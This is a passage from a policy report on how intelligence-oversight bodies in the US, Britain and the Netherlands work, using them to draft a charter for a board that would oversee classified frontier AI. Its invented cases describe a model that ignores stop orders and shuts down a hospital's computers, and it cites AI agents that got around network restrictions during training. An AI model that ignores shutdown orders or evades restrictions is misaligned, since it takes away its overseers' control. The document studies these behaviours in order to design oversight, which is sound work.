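Since 2015, Congress has required the court's judges to appoint an outside adviser with a security clearance, in most circumstances, when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In the 2018 case about the FBI's searches of intercepted messages, such advisers argued that staff should record their reasons for searching for an American before reading what they found. The court largely agreed, and the FBI had to change its procedures. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must name the advisers and give the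 number of their appointments, but it need not record whether their advice changed a ruling. The advisers seldom take part in individual applications like those on Page, so they would probably not have caught the FBI's omissions.

Britain's commissioners have also approved requests based on bad information. In 2019 they learned from MI5 itself that it had been storing intercepted data without proper safeguards, a problem some of its staff had known about for years. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had broken the law from late 2014 until 2019.

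Smaller disputes provide better evidence of influence. MI5 can ask American companies directly for messages they have stored, sometimes going back several years. IPCO worried that MI5 gave too little thought to how much it was asking for. MI5 disagreed about what the law required, so IPCO used its power to demand information and made every agency state the period it wanted messages from. MI5 began making modest changes to its procedures in late 2024.

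The commissioners can also consult a Technology Advisory Panel, whose members come from universities, government and industry. In 2024, panel members joined inspections at MI5 and other agencies and helped IPCO decide which uses of AI to examine. These uses include helping staff prepare warrant applications or analyse intercepted data. IPCO's report lists the panel's meetings and inspections but gives no example of a warrant the panel changed, so its effect is hard to measure. The panel is still a cheap way for judges to get technical help, and an AI board with a technical staff could do the reverse by adding a small panel of lawyers.

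### A ruling the public still cannot read

The FISC also reviews a much larger programme every year. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The collection includes messages between those foreigners and Americans, and FBI staff can search it for a particular American without a warrant.

On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the programme for a year, but the judge objected to tools that agencies use to filter the data, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the ruling requires agencies to redesign the tools to follow the rules on searches for Americans. If so, the court used its power to demand a real change.

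The filtering tools also cast doubt on some encouraging figures. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which its staff published two weeks after the ruling, shows FBI searches for Americans falling from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and gives a compliance rate of 98.5 per cent for searches between April and November 2024. In a one-page note, the Brennan Center responds that the FBI used a filtering tool in 2024 for searches nobody audited, so the figures are not reliable evidence of improvement. An AI operator could produce equally good figures by classifying some uses of a model as routine and leaving them out of the log.

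Outsiders cannot check whether the agencies have obeyed the court, because the ruling is still secret. In the spring, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked for its release within 15 days, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026). Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026) recorded that the administration missed that deadline in May. The legal limit of 180 days for releasing it passed on 13 September. Rijo's *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for the ruling on 24 November. The previous year's ruling came out after 178 days, going by dates from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence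 (ODNI).

Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to conceal misconduct. Officials may have a better reason for the delay in releasing the court's rebuke, but they have not given one publicly. Congress, whose members received a classified copy, let Section 702 expire in June without agreeing on a replacement. The surveillance continued because the court's approval remains valid until March 2027 (EPIC, *The FISA Section 702 Debate*, 2026).

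### The Dutch dispute over speed

Before 2024, the Dutch intelligence services complained that the law requiring TIB's approval hindered their work, according to TIB's letter to parliament (2025). Foreign hackers can move to a new server in minutes, but to follow them the services need a minister's signature and then TIB's ruling. Parliament responded with a temporary law for investigations of countries that carry out cyberattacks. Since July 2024, this law has moved some checks from TIB to CTIVD, the committee that reviews the services' work, and CTIVD can now give binding orders during an operation. Bert Hubert, TIB's technical member, resigned in 2022 over the plan for this law.

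TIB decides about 96 per cent of requests within a week of the minister's approval. If that is too slow, a minister can let the services start immediately, and TIB rules afterwards. Ministers used this emergency procedure for 2.9 per cent of requests in 2025, down from 5.7 per cent in 2023. These figures give no sign that TIB was a serious obstacle, but they don't include the time staff spend writing requests or any operations the services abandoned because asking seemed too much trouble.

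The new law has not clearly made things faster. Only 70 requests were made under it in 2025, and TIB refused three. The law also lets ministers appeal to the country's highest administrative court, and the defence minister did so once. The court overturned TIB's decision because TIB had misunderstood how widely the service would collect data and how it would discard what it did not need. The appeal corrected a mistake, but TIB now writes much longer rulings in case of another appeal, which has delayed some operations.

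TIB has also shown some flexibility. It expected to reject one renewal request under the temporary law, which could have interrupted an operation that had been running for years. It suggested that the service apply under the older law instead, then approved the new request at once. Outsiders cannot tell without the file whether this was a sensible way to avoid a dangerous gap or whether TIB was too accommodating.

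CTIVD, which reviews the services' conduct after the fact, ordered them in 2022 to delete five large datasets they had kept unlawfully. The order followed a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Handling such complaints requires enough staff, and CTIVD reports that its complaints department has only recently recovered from a shortage.

TIB and CTIVD increasingly find that their work overlaps, and both want parliament to merge them when it replaces the current law, probably in 2028. An AI board should likewise combine testing before deployment with monitoring afterwards, because a fault that appears in use may reveal a mistake in the original test.

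### PCLOB's successes and failures

PCLOB's most influential report followed Edward Snowden's leak in June 2013, which revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The FISC had repeatedly approved the programme since 2006, but its first full opinion explaining why the programme was legal came after the leak.

Officials defended the programme as a way to stop terrorist attacks. PCLOB's members, who could read the secret case files, reported in January 2014 that they had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. By three votes to two, the board concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and recommended ending it. Congress ended it in June 2015.

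In a court brief supporting PCLOB's independence, the Brennan Center calls the report instrumental. That is plausible, but the programme also faced other pressures. A separate group of presidential advisers had already recommended ending the government's storage of the records, an appeals court ruled against the programme in May 2015, and the law behind it was about to expire. PCLOB's most distinctive contribution was probably testing the officials' claim of success against evidence the public could not see.

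In July 2014 PCLOB published a more favourable report on Section 702. It found the core of the programme lawful and valuable but recommended changes, including tighter rules on searches for Americans. By early 2016 the government had acted at least partly on all 22 recommendations in the two reports. But a board can achieve a high adoption rate by recommending what agencies already intend to do.

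Later results were mixed. In 2020 PCLOB reported that a smaller phone records programme had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information the FBI did not already have. The NSA had already shut the programme down. In 2023 a three-to-two majority of the board recommended requiring FISC approval for searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans. The following April, a proposal to require warrants for such searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

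PCLOB published its 2026 report on Section 702 after President Trump's dismissals had left Beth Williams as its only member. It therefore has the status of a staff report, and the board did not vote on it. Williams had been in the minority in 2023. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one member, and PCLOB answered that its full board had adopted the rules for such reports in 2024, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

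The report does contain useful information. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that it describes how the government has applied an expanded definition of the companies that must help with surveillance. It also shows that the FBI's searches concerning politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. But the report warns that agents may now be searching for Americans too rarely, partly because they fear punishment for mistakes. That warning may be right, but no colleague was left to write a dissent, so readers can't easily find out how someone with the same access might have argued against it.

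### Why Congress struggles with technical secrets

The political scientist Amy Zegart argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress oversees intelligence badly largely because of its members' incentives. A senator who spends months studying a satellite programme cannot tell voters about it, and few voters or lobby groups would reward the effort. Members have more reason to work on farming or banking, where the results are visible. Zegart also blamed term limits for members of the intelligence committees, which the Senate dropped in 2004.

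Zegart found that limited control over spending also weakened the intelligence committees. Separate appropriations committees control most intelligence spending, so an agency that dislikes an intelligence committee's demands can seek support from the appropriators. Congress could change these rules, but powerful members would have to give up some authority.

If Zegart is right, sending Congress more secret AI reports would not accomplish much by itself, because members would still lack the time to master them and a political reason to try. The Senate committee's inquiry into CIA interrogation shows that Congress can overcome these obstacles, but staff took about five years to investigate and report on one programme. An expert board could do the technical work and give members a narrower question, such as whether to keep paying for a system that failed a particular test, though members might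 still ignore the board's findings.

### PCLOB as a model for AI oversight

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published in 2024, argues that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) shows how independent experts could oversee secret AI. The Biden administration had recently required federal agencies to manage the risks of AI and notify people affected by some decisions, but had exempted national security systems. The article proposes either expanding PCLOB or creating a similar body to oversee those systems.

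The article's case for an AI authority rests on what the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had already done. The board's members had examined highly classified programmes, reached conclusions that agencies disliked and explained much of their reasoning in public. They had not complained in their reports about a lack of access. The AI authority would have a wider mandate, covering every national security use of AI from the decision to deploy a system to its operation. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system. A senior official in each agency would have to tell the authority about existing and proposed systems.

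At the end of 2023, PCLOB had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. All members except the chair worked part-time. Most served about three years, and only one had completed a six-year term. Since its creation in 2007, PCLOB had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments. To address these weaknesses, the article recommends full-time members, higher pay for technical staff and a committee of outside specialists.

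These changes would help, but speed would remain a problem. PCLOB's members approved the latest study of Section 702 in December 2024, and the report came out 16 months later. If METR's trend held, AI time horizons would grow about twentyfold in that time. A report on a frontier model could easily describe a system that its operator had already replaced.

PCLOB's members could judge the phone records programme by asking which investigations had used the records and what happened next. An AI board would also have to run the model, which PCLOB's one technologist could not have done.

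Events since 2024 have weakened the argument most. The proposal treated the independence of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) as a strength to copy, but the president removed most of the board's members within a year. Earlier members' achievements still stand, but the dismissals show that a board can keep its name, staff and access to secrets by law and still lose the disagreement between members that made its reports credible.

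PCLOB is still a good model for investigating a secret programme and explaining it to the public. The nuclear safety board is a better model for testing new systems and getting a prompt answer from the operator, because it does technical work and the operator must reply to it.

### Which features go with results

Overseers seem to have had the clearest effect when they could examine the evidence behind an agency's claims. That was true of PCLOB's work on phone records and Horowitz's review of FBI applications. The FISC and the British commissioners missed serious problems when they relied on what agencies told them. Binding decisions also produced visible changes. Dutch services narrowed operations after TIB refused them, and MI5 changed its procedures after IPCO made a formal demand.

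Advisory reports worked better when Congress had to decide whether to renew a law. In 2015 the phone records programme would have ended if members had done nothing. But such deadlines may not stop a programme, because when Section 702 lapsed this year, surveillance could continue under the court's approval. If Congress wants permission to run an AI system to expire, it has to make sure that no other approval allows the system to keep running.

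The evidence for these conclusions is weak. The overseers work in three countries with different laws, and each has several features that might explain its results. Suppose two of four overseers succeeded, and researchers compared all four on five features unrelated to success, each as likely to be present as absent. The chance that at least one feature would be present in both successful overseers and absent from the other two is about 28 per cent.

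The cases that become public are also an unrepresentative sample of what overseers have done. The phone records report is famous partly because Snowden had already revealed the programme. An overseer might have prevented something worse without anyone outside knowing. Agencies that accept strong oversight may also have been more law-abiding to begin with, so overseers may get credit for conduct they did not cause.

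An AI board could produce better evidence of how well it works by publishing the share of planted faults it caught. None of the surveillance overseers publishes such a figure.

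## A sample charter, tested on two cases

Two published blueprints come close to describing an expert board for classified frontier AI. One would give a board great power over a secret government project, and the other has better rules for keeping overseers independent.

### A binding board inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, supposes that the US government has taken direct control of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. She takes no position on whether the government should do this, and asks only how to make such a project less dangerous.

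Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, with the same access to data centres, information and staff as the project's own contractors. The project would need the board's permission at four checkpoints: before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Engineers would present a safety case each time, and only a supermajority of the board could let them continue. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely, because nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models far more capable than those of 2025.

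Any engineer could halt a training run by contacting a duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need more senior approval, and the board would decide when to resume. The board would also approve red lines on how much authority AI systems could have over research. She notes that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. She would therefore cap the speed-up but doesn't suggest a figure.

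The blueprint doesn't specify the board's size, term length, quorum or budget. The president could order a halt, but elected officials would have no procedure for overruling the board when it refuses permission. On a seven-member board that needed five votes to grant permission, three members could hold up the whole project. A president who disagreed with them would have a strong reason to dismiss them, and after *Slaughter* probably could.

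### Four requirements and a term sheet

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to state publicly who can stop it. They would accept an answer only if it included:

- a named person who is responsible for the decision
- the date on which the arrangement took effect
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
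- a stop that someone has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or an admission that neither has happened.

A small independent body would judge the answers. Under its term sheet, it would have five to seven members from fields such as AI safety, public health, investment and law. They would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. AI companies and large investors would pay into a common fund, with no contributor providing more than 20 per cent. The body would publish each judgment beside the organisation's reply, and would close after two years if no laboratory or fund had taken part.

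Rosenbacke and colleagues would have a separate team inside each laboratory, rather than this body, examine models. That team would have a contractual right to stop certain actions. They list the rules this right still needs, including what evidence justifies a stop, how long it lasts and how a laboratory can appeal. For secret government programmes, they would let officials classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence.

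The four requirements are useful because an outsider can check whether an answer meets them. Meeting them doesn't show that the decision was good, since a named official can approve a dangerous system on a recorded date. Letting members remove one another keeps politicians out of the process, but on a board of seven it would also let four members expel a persistent critic. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in organisations keeping such records.

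### The charter

The sample charter below puts the board in the legislative branch, where a president has the weakest claim to dismiss its members.

| Clause | Rule | Reason | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test each classified frontier AI system that crosses a capability threshold for failures listed by Congress, such as ignoring an order to stop | Cleared members of Congress can compare the work with the list | Approval before training, which could catch danger earlier but would delay more work |
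| Powers | Investigate, test and recommend, with a reply from the agency's head within 10 days. No agency may pay for operational use until 28 days after it certifies that the board has what it asked for | Congress imposes the wait, so the board gives no orders | A veto, which would probably put the members under the president's control |
| Members | Seven. Each party's leaders in Congress choose three, and those six choose a chair from a National Academies list. Four form a quorum, and a majority of those present decides | One party's three members can neither act alone nor block a full board by staying away | Five members, who are easier to find but leave less margin for vacancies |
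| Terms | Ten years, not renewable, with staggered endings. Members stay until their successors arrive, and only Congress can remove them, for neglect or misconduct | Nobody has to please a politician to win a second term | Five years, which would bring in newer expertise |
| Access | Direct access to systems, records and staff, with enough computing power for tests. Three judges review any refusal of a clearance | The operator should not choose the evidence | Documents on request, which is safer for secrets but easier to obstruct |
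| Money | A five-year budget that the Treasury pays automatically | Nobody can punish a finding in the next budget | A yearly vote, which gives Congress more control |
| Publication | Full findings go to cleared members of Congress at once. A public summary follows 10 days after the vote, except for any sentence to which an official signs an objection | An operator cannot delay a summary by failing to reply | A 30-day limit, which allows more checking but could leave the public uninformed until the system is in use |
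| Override | The president may authorise use during the wait for up to 14 days, with a copy to the board first and notice to Congress within 48 hours. Only Congress can extend the order, and the public learns of it within 90 days | The person who accepts the risk has to sign for it | No override, which would give a president more reason to attack the board |

The wait is short because, on METR's trend, time horizons grow by about 19 per cent in 28 days.

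### Case one: a secret model crosses the threshold

In this invented case, an intelligence agency has a model that looks for weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The law sets the threshold at breaking into 10 of 20 practice networks. It also requires a model to obey orders to stop, with less than one failure in 10,000 attempts.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model breaks into 14 of the 20 practice networks in the agency's own test |
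| 1 | The agency notifies the board |
| 2 | The agency certifies that the board has the model, its tools and its records, which starts the 28-day wait |
| 3–15 | The board's staff order the model to stop 30,000 times, and it ignores 12 of the orders |
| 16 | The board sends the agency a draft finding |
| 18 | The agency objects that some of the 12 failures were harmless delays |
| 20 | The board accepts this for four of them, and votes 5–2 that the model has a listed fault |
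| 21 | The president authorises 14 days of use, because foreign hackers appear to be inside an American power company's network |
| 23 | Leaders of both parties in Congress receive the order, the finding and the dissent |
| 30 | The agency's head rejects the board's advice to repair the model first, the wait ends, and the board publishes its summary |

The tests finish on time because the agency lends enough computing power to run 200 copies of the model. With 100 copies, the tests would end on day 28, leaving two days for the objection and the vote. The agency's objection improves the finding but doesn't change the result. A model that only just met the standard would ignore three orders on average, and would ignore eight or more in about 1 per cent of tests.

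The public summary reports that the board reviewed one national security system and found a fault of a kind listed in the law. An official has signed an objection to naming the fault, so the summary has a marked gap where the name would be. The summary also leaves out the president's order, which can stay secret for now. An outsider learns that the board found a fault in a system its government wanted, which is valuable evidence of the board's independence, but can't tell that the agency is already using the system.

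The charter works well up to day 23. The board reaches a finding, the president can respond to an attack, and congressional leaders see both sides of the argument while they can still act.

The charter fails on day 30, when the waiting period ends and the president's order becomes unnecessary. The order would have expired on day 35 unless Congress extended it, but now the agency can keep using a model with a known fault without a vote in Congress. A president willing to wait nine more days could use the model without issuing an override at all.

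After an adverse finding, a better-drafted law could cut off money from day 30 unless the cabinet secretary or intelligence chief responsible for the agency signed a certificate. The certificate would state either that the agency had repaired the fault or that the official accepted the risk, and it would expire after 90 days. The executive branch would still make the decision, so this should be easier to defend in court than a veto by the board. It would also meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' requirement for a named person. Officials might come to sign routinely, but Congress would know whom to question after an accident.

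The charter's other weakness is that the clock starts on day 0, when the agency tests the model, which may be long after the model became dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar delay at OpenAI, where AI agents got around network restrictions during training and testing. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

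A testing schedule would shorten such delays. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, whenever a listed ability appeared, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's rules called for new tests each time it doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. The charter should require tests at each doubling, because a model could gain a great deal of ability between tests under a sixfold rule. A schedule would not help if the agency hid the model or its results.

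### Case two: a president wants the board silenced

This case is also invented. A year later, the model ignores an order to stop during a real operation and shuts down a foreign hospital's computers. The board is preparing a report on the failure, and the president who authorised the model's first use wants to block it.

The president first announces the dismissal of all seven members. They stay in office because Congress appointed them, although the president disputes this in court. Leaders of the president's party then persuade their three appointees to resign and name no replacements. That leaves four members, exactly enough for a quorum. Finally, the president suspends one remaining member's clearance. That member still holds office but can't attend a secret meeting, so the board can no longer vote on the report.

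A full board needs to lose four members before its quorum ends. How long that takes depends on the method:

| Method | What it takes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals, if the board were in the executive branch | Four dismissals | One day |
| Leaving seats empty when terms end, if members could not stay on | Four expired terms | 4.3 to 5.7 years |
| Not replacing members who resign, if they stay five years on average | Four resignations | About 3.8 years on average |
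| The method in this case | Three resignations and one suspended clearance | One day |

Vacancies reduce the number of dismissals a president needs to end a board's quorum. PCLOB had only four members before the January 2025 dismissals, so dismissing two would have been enough. Quorums also lapse without dismissals. PCLOB lacked a quorum in 2017–18 and 2021–22, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

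The loss of a quorum may not persuade courts to reinstate dismissed members. Two of PCLOB's dismissed members argued that their removal would stop the board from doing its job. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, answered that the Supreme Court had paused orders reinstating members of other boards despite similar arguments.

The law therefore has to state what the staff can do without a quorum. PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024) is a useful precedent, partly because its gaps show what to change.

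| Duty | PCLOB without a quorum | AI board without a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Continue open reviews | Staff may, unless the remaining members unanimously stop them | Staff must |
| Start new reviews | Staff may work only on projects that a full quorum opened | A review starts automatically when a system crosses the threshold |
| Report problems | Staff may publish a report if every remaining member approves, but not if no members remain | Staff send faults directly to cleared members of Congress |
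| Obtain evidence | Staff may request documents, but nobody may ask the attorney general for a subpoena | Staff keep their access, and a congressional committee may issue a subpoena |
| Publish regular figures | Staff send Congress a short statement that there is no quorum | Staff publish the figures and the date on which the quorum ended |
| Declare that a system passed | Not one of its duties | Nobody may |

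PCLOB's rules give a single remaining member control over every staff report. A president who wanted to silence the board could leave one loyal member in place or remove everyone. Letting the AI board's staff write to Congress without permission would keep either tactic from working. However, the staff should not be able to approve a system, because that would reward a president for removing the members.

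Other agencies have prepared for losing a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board regained its quorum in December 2025. The next month it authorised its regional directors to process complaints and run union elections if it lost its quorum again, according to the law firm Proskauer.

In the invented case, the staff finish the report and send it to the intelligence committees, so the president can't keep the failure from Congress. The seven-member board can also keep operating after one party's appointees resign, though it can't lose another member. But the board can't adopt the report as its own, and the president's allies dismiss the report as the work of unelected staff.

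Congress could have prevented the last step by basing the quorum only on members whose clearances were not suspended. Two of the remaining three members could then adopt the report. Such a small group should be able to issue warnings but not to pass a system. The judges who review clearances might also restore the fourth member, though the president could cite *Egan* and refuse to comply.

No wording can protect the board if the president suspends everyone's clearance, including the staff's. But under the charter, doing so would hold up new systems. An agency can't honestly certify that the board has what it asked for when nobody from the board can enter the building, so the 28-day wait for any new system never begins. The president would have to sign a 14-day override for each one and then ask Congress for more time. An official might sign a false certificate instead, and the prosecutors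 who could bring charges also work for the president.

### Warning signs in a real board

An outsider, or a member of Congress with limited time, could look for these signs:

- Two or more of seven seats have stood empty for six months, so two more departures would end the quorum.
- Reports come from the staff or a single member, with no vote and no dissent.
- Summaries arrive late, and no official has signed an objection explaining why.
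- The board can't point to any decision that changed after it objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops may mean either careful supervision or careless operators.
- Agencies bring new models into service before the board has finished with the old ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the backlog "review debt", and would publish how long each model took to build and how long it took to check.
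- Officials raise the threshold or relax the pass mark soon after an important system fails.
- The same official keeps renewing permission to use a system with a known fault.
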